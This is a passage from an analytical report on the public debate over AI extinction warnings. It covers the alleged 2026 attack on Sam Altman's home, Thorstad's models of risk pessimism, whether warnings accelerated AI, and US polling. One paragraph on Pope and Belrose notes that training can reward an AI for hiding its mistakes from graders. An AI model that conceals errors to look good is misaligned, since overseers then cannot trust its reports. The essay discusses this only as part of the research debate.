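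It is hard to measure whether talk of extinction crowds out other problems. Suppose a newspaper used to run 100 stories a year about AI, 80 of them about present harms, and now runs 300, 150 of them about present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 80% to 50%, but their number has nearly doubled. Critics could call this distraction, and defenders could say that fear of extinction had brought new readers to the whole subject. To decide between them, we would need to know how many stories about present harms the newspaper would have run if nobody had mentioned extinction.

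Extinction warnings may also hold attention less well than either side assumes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They also argue that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, present harms can attract public concern quite well despite talk of extinction.

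There is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms. The critics' case now depends mostly on whether governments and funders have neglected those harms because of talk of extinction, which is still an open question.

### Incitement

Prosecutors say that early on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They allege that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair, and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was injured.

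The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that, according to the federal complaint, Moreno-Gama was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document that described a plan to kill Altman, listed other AI executives, and referred to humanity's "impending extinction" by AI. He pleaded not guilty to charges that include attempted murder. At a July hearing, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that police had also been looking for a possible accomplice, and that a young woman had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

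Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports a fuller version of the argument from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic. She said nobody should be surprised if someone takes extreme action when prominent people keep insisting extinction is imminent. In her view, apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers who want a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence.

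#### What the groups knew

Moreno-Gama had joined the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the most powerful AI systems, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was close to midnight and "time to actually act". PauseAI says none of the messages explicitly called for violence. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), moderators had found one message ambiguous and given him a warning.

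He also joined the forum of Stop AI, a smaller group that breaks the law non-violently, including by blocking doors, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting after someone told him it would. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion piece, adds that he had written online about "Luigi'ing" the heads of technology companies, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering a health insurer's chief executive.

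The political website Garry's List, in *From AI doomerism to Molotov cocktail*, accuses PauseAI of a cover-up. It says that PauseAI gave Moreno-Gama six community roles, deleted his messages after the attack, and deleted another member's warning about violent rhetoric. PauseAI says that deleting messages is a normal part of banning someone, and that the moderator stopped when they realised investigators might need them. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, said that he never had any official role. Both statements about his roles may be true, because a "role" on a chat server can be just a coloured label. If moderators did delete a warning about violent rhetoric, that would be a more serious failing.

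All the groups involved condemned the attack. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman. The head of the Future of Life Institute, which is PauseAI's largest funder, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible".

#### Other threats

The other well-documented case comes from inside the movement. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at its offices. Kirchner had reportedly suggested giving up non-violence and allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders in the argument that followed, and Stop AI had removed him. He was still missing in April 2026. Elmore had earlier expelled both of Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law.

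Many other incidents have little or no known connection with extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired shots into the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. The councillor found a note that read "No data centers". Police arrested two people after a gunshot near Altman's home on 12 April, but Nolan (2026) says in *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* that it was unclear whether Altman was the target. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) report in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic threatened to skin employees' children, and that his stated grievance was an alleged theft.

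Some experts say the AI industry's own rhetoric contributes to anti-tech extremism, because people can become desperate when they hear that AI is inevitable and will disrupt their lives (Combs, 2026, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*). Executives have also warned of mass unemployment and mass destruction. If grave warnings count as incitement, Krishnan's accusation also applies to Altman.

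#### Does the belief lead to violence?

People sometimes taunt AI safety researchers by saying that anyone who really believed AI could kill everyone would be bombing AI companies. *You can't trust violence* answers that terrorism would backfire by discrediting the movement and giving governments a reason to act against it. It also argues that blaming people who raise the alarm for someone else's actions is a double standard.

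The tactical argument against violence seems right, since one firebomb would not stop several companies in several countries and would make it harder to persuade politicians to regulate them. But that argument has to convince every listener, including those who are ill or desperate. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, rejected blame for the attack but accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a licence for extreme action, so he wants the field to work to prevent radicalisation. *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* also concedes that a few people who worry about AI come close to unacceptable rhetoric, and that sincere belief doesn't excuse every choice of words.

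Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against lumping campaigners for a pause together with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks ignoring the campaigners is dangerous too, and points out that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI argues that peaceful protest gives people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible, but any protest group would say it, and Kirchner's case shows that joining one doesn't always help.

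If the complaint is accurate, the fear of extinction influenced whom Moreno-Gama attacked. The complaint is much weaker evidence that he would have been peaceful without that fear, particularly if he was psychotic. The two cases show that the belief can give a violent person a motive, as beliefs about abortion and animal rights have done, but they are far too few to show how often it does. They give people who warn of extinction good reason to condemn violence clearly and report threats, but they aren't evidence that the warnings are false, since a deranged person could attack a chemical plant that really was poisoning the town.

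## Does pessimism help or hurt the case for reducing the risk?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a higher risk of extinction often weakens the case for reducing it, though most people who warn of extinction assume the opposite. He reasons that if humanity is likely to die out soon anyway, it has less of a future to protect, so protecting it is worth less.

Thorstad addresses researchers who think that existential risk this century is high and that reducing it has astronomical value, far more than fighting poverty or disease, because an enormous number of people could live in the future. He uses a figure of 20% for the risk this century, and Toby Ord's figure for all causes is one in six. Thorstad grants that future people may count as much as present ones, but argues that the two beliefs still conflict unless these researchers make a further assumption.

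### The simple model

Thorstad starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. If a century counts only when humanity gets through it, the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

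At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4*v*. At 0.1% it is worth 999*v*.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a tenth and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of getting through this century rises by 0.1*r*. Getting through it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, a total of *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore 0.1*r* × *v*/*r*, or 0.1*v*, whatever the initial risk. If the risk is 20%, the work has a 2% chance of saving a future worth 5*v*, and if the risk is 0.1%, it has a 0.01% chance of saving a future worth 1,000*v*.

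So on this model pessimism makes no difference. Even removing this century's risk completely would add only *v*, the value of a century of human life, which is large but not astronomical. Thorstad points out that cutting the risk by one trillionth of its level would add a trillionth of *v*, which may be worth less than lifting several people out of poverty.

Under other assumptions, pessimism weakens the case for reducing the risk. Halving a large risk could be harder than halving a small one, so it may be fairer to compare cuts of the same number of percentage points. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5*v* if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 0.005*v* if it is 20%.

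Future centuries might also be worth more than this one because more people will live in them, or live better. If the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the hundredth a hundred times, and so on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 50*v* at a risk of 0.2% and 0.5*v* at 20%. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the figures are 49,950*v* and 4.5*v*. Growth raises the value of the work at every level of risk, but far more for optimists. Without growth, even cutting the risk in every century by a tenth would be worth only five-ninths of *v* to someone who puts the risk at 20% per century.

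Thorstad argues that people who estimate existential risk as low have a stronger case for protecting the distant future than people who estimate it as high, whether they are gloomy or cheerful. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) uses the word "optimism" for this outlook, which could give the impression that he wants people to cheer up.

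The argument also doesn't affect the case for protecting people alive today. About 8.3 billion people are alive now. Cutting a 20% risk of extinction by a tenth would save 166 million of them on average, while cutting a 0.1% risk by a tenth would save 830,000. For anyone who cares mainly about the living, the value of the work rises in proportion to the risk. Thorstad allows that some efforts might be worth their cost for this reason alone.

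### The time of perils

The usual way to defend the astronomical value of reducing the risk is to say that the risk is high now but will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations commonly pass through a "time of perils", and that those that get through are fairly safe. During this time they have the technology to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth still raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, but survivors can expect 999*v* after this century instead of 4*v*. The gain is 0.02 × 1,000*v*, or 20*v*, 200 times as much as before.

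The result depends heavily on how soon the danger passes and how far the risk then falls. The table gives the value of the same cut in risk, assuming a risk of 20% per century until the danger passes.

| How long the danger lasts | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2*v* | 20*v* | 200*v* |
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 5 centuries | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 82*v* |
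| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 27*v* |
| 20 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.4*v* | 3*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. If the danger lasts only the weekend, it makes sense to do a lot to survive it, because a long life may follow. If it lasts all year, almost nothing will help, and it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

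A high estimate of present risk can therefore strengthen the case if the danger is brief. If the danger lasts *N* centuries, with a risk of *r* in each, the main part of the gain is proportional to *r*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>, which is largest when *r* is 1/*N*. If only this century is dangerous, more pessimism always makes the work more valuable. If the next ten centuries are dangerous, pessimism strengthens the case up to a risk of 10% per century and weakens it beyond that. Pessimism about whether the danger will ever end damages the case most.

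### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad doubts that the current period of high risk will pass soon enough. Ord, like Sagan, hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as those countries' governments do. Such a government might take extinction much more seriously, but lowering the risk from 20% to 0.1% would require a 200-fold reduction.

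Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that people should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety as they get richer, because buying more things matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Some economists think pollution follows this pattern. Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's argument one of the best for a time of perils, but objects that his model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists blame new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a machine that can deflect asteroids could be used to steer one into Earth. Countries also tend to underspend on anything that protects everybody, because each would rather let the others pay.

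Settling other planets would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence could take over the Earth and then be defeated by "a few stubborn Martian colonists".

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". The later version finds the arguments for it inconclusive. Both versions discuss the most important argument only in a footnote. Many people who fear AI also think that a well-behaved superintelligence could end the danger by managing all the other risks. Thorstad says the question would take too much space, which is understandable in a philosophy paper, but his argument therefore doesn't address the version of the hypothesis that AI safety researchers are most likely to believe.

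Matthew Rendall defends something close to that version in *Extinction risk and longtermism*. He distinguishes dangers that continue for as long as people are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from dangers that come with a transition. Humanity might face the arrival of superintelligence only once. If humanity survives, or if superintelligence turns out to be impossible, it won't face the same risk again every century. Still, in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), Rendall suspects that without a game-changer, "in the long run we're stuffed".

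Rendall also objects to using a single rate of risk when nobody knows the true one. Nicholas Stern's influential British review of climate economics assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of Stern's rate, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the two chances of survival rather than the rates, which gives about 18%. Uncertainty about the risk therefore makes a long future much more likely than Stern's rate alone implies.

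Commenters on a forum version of the argument, also called *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, disagreed about who had the burden of proof. One pointed out that humanity's long survival shows the risk used to be low. This commenter argued that anyone who thinks it is now 20% already believes in a sudden change, so expecting a change back isn't much stranger than expecting the high risk to continue. Another replied that risk might also oscillate or wander, and that guessing without looking at particular technologies was not very useful. The first commenter conceded that leaving out oscillation was a large omission. Thorstad answered most objections by asking people to write down their models.

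Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* examines the AI version in more detail and lists 18 premises that this version may need. They include the claims that misaligned AI is a serious threat, that aligned AI could deal with every other threat and keep doing so, and that the long future would be good, including for animals. The research group says the list is provisional and some premises may be unnecessary. Still, it thinks a low credence in this version is reasonable, and that anyone relying on it alone may have to act on a probability below 1%.

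Even a low credence that the danger is temporary can greatly raise the value of reducing it, though. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after one century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. For them the cut is worth 0.1 × 20*v* + 0.9 × 0.1*v*, or about 2.1*v*, which is 21 times the value on the simple model. The value would be astronomical only if they also gave some chance to a much safer or richer future, and the less likely that future is, the more the case depends on a remote chance of an enormous gain. Many people distrust that kind of reasoning whatever they think about AI.

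Thorstad's argument therefore does limited damage to the case for AI safety work. Someone who expects superintelligence within decades has a reason to think the danger will be brief, and many of the people the work might save are already alive. The argument is a more serious problem for anyone who expects one dangerous technology after another and still claims that protecting the distant future matters more than every other cause.

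### Does believing in extinction make people impatient?

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion about how people would behave in *The Paradox of Doom*. People value future benefits less than present ones partly because they might not live to enjoy them. Suppose that in any year a person has a probability *m* of dying and humanity has a probability *M* of going extinct. A selfish person multiplies the value of next year's benefits by (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*), so both risks reduce it in the same way.

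People who care about their descendants as much as themselves worry less about their own risk of death, *m*, because their children can enjoy what they leave behind. If births exactly replace deaths, *m* disappears and only the risk of extinction, 1 − *M*, remains, since having children can't insure anyone against extinction. Growiec and Prettner infer that people who come to believe the risk of extinction is high become less patient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

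The size of the effect depends on the forecast. A 20% risk of extinction over a century is about 0.22% a year, which lowers the value of a benefit 30 years away by only about 6%. An even chance of extinction within ten years is about 6.7% a year, which lowers the value of the same benefit by almost 90%. Nate Soares's neglect of his retirement account is roughly what the theory implies for someone with his forecast.

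But Soares also works full time on preventing extinction, and Growiec and Prettner allow for this. People who think a particular remedy will work can pay for it and expect the risk to fall. This exception is large because hardly anyone pays for a remedy they think is useless. The paper also derives how strongly people should discount the future without modelling a decision to spend money on safety, so the paradox is a plausible inference rather than an observed effect. The practical lesson is that a warning without a credible remedy may discourage people from planning ahead.

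### Did the warnings speed up AI?

Some critics say warnings about AI have already backfired in a more direct way. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that people who wanted to slow AI down persuaded ambitious founders that it would be the most powerful technology in history, and that the founders then set out to build it. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) made much the same charge.

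There is a lot of evidence connecting the people concerned about AI risk to the companies building AI. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, had given money to Yudkowsky's institute and met one of DeepMind's founders at the institute's event. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the rationalists, was also an early investor in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference in 2015 and helped to found OpenAI months later. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Some of OpenAI's staff left to start Anthropic in 2021, citing concerns about alignment, and Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX soon invested $500 million in Anthropic. From 2015, the leaders of AI companies also recruited at effective altruism conferences.

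Landau-Taylor says the result was predictable. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, including the head of MIRI at the time, whether raising awareness might inspire people to speed up the research. He says both knew the argument and agreed that this could happen, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the harm.

Some insiders largely accept the charge. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes a discussion on the rationalist forum LessWrong, which concludes that effective altruism and the rationality community played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a world without the three companies would feel better. The blog's author, who is much less worried about AI, is impressed by how much influence the movements have had.

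Emails from OpenAI's early days also fit this pattern. In a May 2015 message reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Sam Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, somebody other than Google should do it first. According to a commenter on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, both men had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and met him at least once that year.

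These facts show that the warnings influenced who built AI, but not how much later AI would have arrived without them. Faster chips, films about robot uprisings and Deep Blue's victory at chess had already made thinking machines a familiar idea. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, while working on translation. One guess from within the rationalist community is that AI would be six months to a year behind where it is now without Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Some people give individual companies more credit, because OpenAI bet on making language models bigger when few others wanted to.

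A delay might also have had drawbacks. Chips would have kept improving, so a company that discovered the power of large models later could have advanced faster, with less discussion of what might go wrong. People who make this argument tend to be glad that the leading companies have safety teams, but Landau-Taylor could reply that the teams mostly make it easier for worried people to take jobs there.

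A moderate warning may be more likely to have this effect than an extreme one. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's forecast has little reason to start an AI company, but someone who thinks the risk is 10% or 20%, and that a careful builder could reduce it, has a good reason to. Jacob Coxon described the second attitude among his colleagues at Anthropic. If so, the claim that AI is dangerous backfired mainly because it was combined with the belief that nobody could stop it.

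Landau-Taylor expects the same mistake in Washington. If advocates convince the US government that AI is too powerful for private companies, he says, the government will fund AI research for military purposes instead of stopping it. He also thinks delay would be useless because American institutions are getting worse, so a later government would handle AI less well.

Many advocates want time for another reason. They hope to learn how to control AI systems, and technical knowledge usually accumulates even when governments deteriorate. A commenter in the forum thread *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* accepts some of Landau-Taylor's criticism but adds that dangerous AI would probably cause smaller disasters first, and that slower development would give people time to learn from them. Landau-Taylor's warning about the military is harder to answer. Governments have often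 reacted to powerful technologies by trying to get them before their rivals, and advocates can't ensure that military leaders who hear that AI is powerful will also heed the warning that it is dangerous.

### Death with dignity

Advocates also disagree about how pessimistic to sound. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing a new MIRI strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard, so people should aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. When readers asked whether this was an April Fool's joke, he replied, roughly, that they could treat it as one if they liked.

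Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post rejects giving up, although it reads like a surrender. It measures dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so doubling the odds always adds one unit, or "bit". Raising humanity's chance from 1% to about 2% therefore adds as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%, although the second improvement saves about seventeen times as many people on average. This measure can make a small improvement feel more worthwhile to someone who thinks success is very unlikely, but it usually doesn't change which action is best, because a higher chance of survival always means more dignity.

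He also warned that despair can tempt people to act unethically, or to assume something convenient, such as that a favourite plan will work, because otherwise there seems to be no hope. The post tried to change tone and motivation, not Yudkowsky's forecast, which was already very dark. Its title was poorly suited to this, since many more people would see it than would read the explanation about logarithms.

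By September 2025, when he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI had moved its main effort from technical research to persuading governments and the public. The book calls for an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Its title is as blunt as the 2022 post, and the forecast hasn't softened, but the word "if" implies that people can still choose not to build superintelligence.

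Soares defended the bluntness in a 2025 essay, "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger". In his experience, listeners respond better to people who state their fears plainly than to those who seem embarrassed by them. If an advocate expects extinction, softening the message to a vague concern about "risks" also misleads people about what the advocate believes. But someone who thinks the chance is 10% can't honestly use a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so a movement that speaks with Yudkowsky's confidence would misrepresent many of its members.

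### "AI is easy to control"

AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose dispute the forecast itself. Their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%, which they consider worth some attention but not the main danger facing the world.

Pope and Belrose argue that people have far more control over an AI than over each other. Parents and governments can influence a child only from outside, and they still produce mostly decent adults. The builders of an AI can read and change every number inside it, rerun the same situation thousands of times, and use training to adjust whatever parts led to a bad answer. Pope and Belrose also think AI learns ordinary human values early because they are common in its training data and fairly simple compared with the skills it would need to deceive people.

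Access to every number in a model is an advantage, but it doesn't tell researchers what the numbers do. Training also rewards behaviour that looks good to the grader, which may include hiding mistakes. In 2026 Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which suggests that control is not so easy that the people working on it think they have finished. Pope and Belrose could answer that today's systems mostly do what people ask, which earlier pessimists gave no reason to expect.

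If the danger lasts one century and the risk then falls to 0.1%, a lower present risk weakens the case for safety work, as most people would expect. Cutting a 1% risk by a tenth is worth about 1*v*, compared with 20*v* for a 20% risk. So people who believe in such a time of perils can't use Thorstad's argument to say that the size of the present risk doesn't matter.

### Amodei and the doomer label

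Dario Amodei has objected to the label "doomer" for years. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" he says people take him for a pessimist because he talks so much about risk, but he does so because he sees the risks as the main obstacle to a very good future. He told an interviewer in 2025 that the label made him angry, and mentioned that his father had died of an illness that became much more treatable a few years later.

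In "The Adolescence of Technology", published in January 2026, Dario Amodei asks people to avoid "doomerism". He uses the word for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he thinks is false and could be self-fulfilling, and also for treating AI risk almost as a religion. He complains that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024 and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence.

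Amodei rejects a doomsaying tone and the fatalism he associates with it, but his own forecast is not cheerful. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, which would make him "AGI-alarmed" on Rob Bensinger's scale, a more pessimistic category than Ord's. In September 2026 he changed his proposed remedy and called for the industry to slow down, but he had been giving high estimates of the risk long before that.

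His complaint about fatalism is fair, but it hardly applies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who are campaigning for a treaty.

### Existential hope

Others want to spend more time describing what could go right. Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt introduced the term "existential hope" in a short 2015 paper. They defined an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large part of the future's expected value. They borrowed J. R. R. Tolkien's word "eucatastrophe" for the opposite, an event that greatly increases that value, and existential hope is the chance of one. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit in San Francisco, later built a programme around the idea, with interviews and courses in which people imagine futures they would want to live in.

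The programme doesn't require anyone to lower their P(doom), and Ord kept his at one in six. It changes the tone, and to some extent the strategy. In Thorstad's model, it tries to raise *v* instead of reducing *r*. This hope can also support safety work, because a better future after the danger makes getting through it more valuable. But it could weaken support for that work among people who hear only about the benefits and want them as soon as possible.

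### Bostrom on accepting some risk

Bostrom has recently given those benefits much more weight. He imagined a good outcome in *Deep Utopia*, and in his 2026 paper "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" he asks how much risk people alive today should accept to reach it.

He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die, mostly of ageing, and superintelligence might find a cure. Suppose an average person has 40 years left, and would have 1,400 if medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Building superintelligence immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *p* is the chance that it kills everyone, which is true for any *p* below about 97%.

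Bostrom still thinks waiting may be worthwhile if it makes the technology safer. Suppose 0.75% of people die each year and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. A year's delay then lets more of today's people live to receive the cure if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Early safety research might easily achieve this, but later research might not. Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom finds it best to move quickly until the system is nearly ready, pause briefly to make it safer, and then deploy it.

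Bostrom reached this conclusion by counting only people who already exist, as the paper states, not by making a lower forecast. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he had counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

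## How does the public see people who warn of extinction?

How well a warning works depends partly on what listeners already fear and whom they believe. Commentators often fail to distinguish whether people fear extinction, whether they trust those who warn of it, and whether they think of those people as doomsayers. A person can fear AI, distrust everyone who works at an AI company, and have never heard the word "doomer".

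### How many people fear extinction?

Several American polls have asked about this since autumn 2025, and their results differ widely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News. YouGov asked about technology in general in February 2026, and The Argument polled voters around the start of June. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

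| Date | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| 18 February – 1 March 2026 | 2,177 US adults | How concerned are you that a technology will cause the end of the human race? | 41% somewhat or very concerned |
| 29 May – 3 June 2026 | 3,008 US voters | Is AI likely to cause human extinction? | About a quarter say likely |
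| September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

The differences between these figures are much more likely to come from pollsters measuring different things than from fear of extinction halving by June 2026 and then almost tripling by September. Nearly anyone can agree that a future system "could potentially" threaten survival, while the February question, which didn't mention AI specifically, was about a technology that *will* end the human race.

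"Concerned" is also ambiguous. A parent may be very concerned about kidnapping because it would be so terrible, while knowing that it is extremely rare. Similarly, some of Quinnipiac's 73% may think extinction very unlikely. The October 2025 question avoids this problem by asking about likelihood, but respondents had to decide for themselves what "somewhat likely" meant, and some may have had 10% in mind.

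Headlines tend to blur the difference between seeing a moderate risk and being afraid. In mid-September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, while Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described a similar share as afraid. Landymore (2026) covered a Politico poll that week under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

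### Did the warnings of September 2026 change anyone's mind?

Quinnipiac has asked Americans more than once whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In March, 55% said it would, up 11 points in about a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September, the figure was 53%. So the warnings don't seem to have changed Americans' general view of AI, which had worsened well before Coxon resigned.

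That view had already levelled off by the summer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 people, most of whom answered both. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the United States over ten years was 42% in February and March and 39% in June and July, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres near respondents' homes rose from 49% to 61%, so opinions on AI can evidently change quickly when the question is about something local.

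Unlike those two repeated questions, one in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* mentions extinction. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI will end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The only two readings are three years apart, so they cannot show how much of the rise happened in September.

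Still, a fear that was once equally common among Democrats and Republicans now divides them. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Some of this gap predates Coxon's posts, since in February Democrats were already nine points more likely than Republicans to fear extinction by technology. Donald Trump, who called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, may also have influenced Republicans.

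There is less evidence from other countries. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found growing worry in Britain too, but about AI's impact in general. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned and 16% more excited. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. If fear of extinction follows the same pattern, the American polls overstate how frightened people are elsewhere.

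### A fear that few people act on

Many people who fear extinction from AI give the risk little attention. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI among their two most important issues. SmarterArticles points out that 85% of chatbot users in the Yahoo News survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. It also describes someone who reads that AI may kill everyone and then asks a chatbot to draft an email.

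People can fear extinction from AI and still use chatbots without being inconsistent, because one person giving up chatbots wouldn't noticeably reduce the risk, just as selling one car wouldn't noticeably slow climate change. Many respondents may also have given the pollster a quick answer to a question they had never thought about before.

The Argument's staff warned against assuming that AI will stay a minor issue. They said polls on abortion didn't show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. One of them worried that only a crisis would make voters care about AI in the same way.

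Americans want fairly moderate action on AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. When respondents had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own to harm it. People who warn of extinction usually emphasize the second danger, so the public agrees more with the remedy they propose than with their view of the threat.

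### Whom do people trust?

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% must have shared Dario Amodei's worry to some degree while having little or no trust in AI leaders like him.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, Bryson Gillette's autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published the survey. People chose university AI researchers most often. International bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists also ranked fairly high, while one in five people trusted nobody.

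Among respondents who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact, 30% trusted nobody. This counts against the idea that people fear AI because they believe a few persuasive doomsayers. For many of these respondents, fear of AI and distrust of experts probably share a source, such as a belief that powerful people don't look after ordinary ones.

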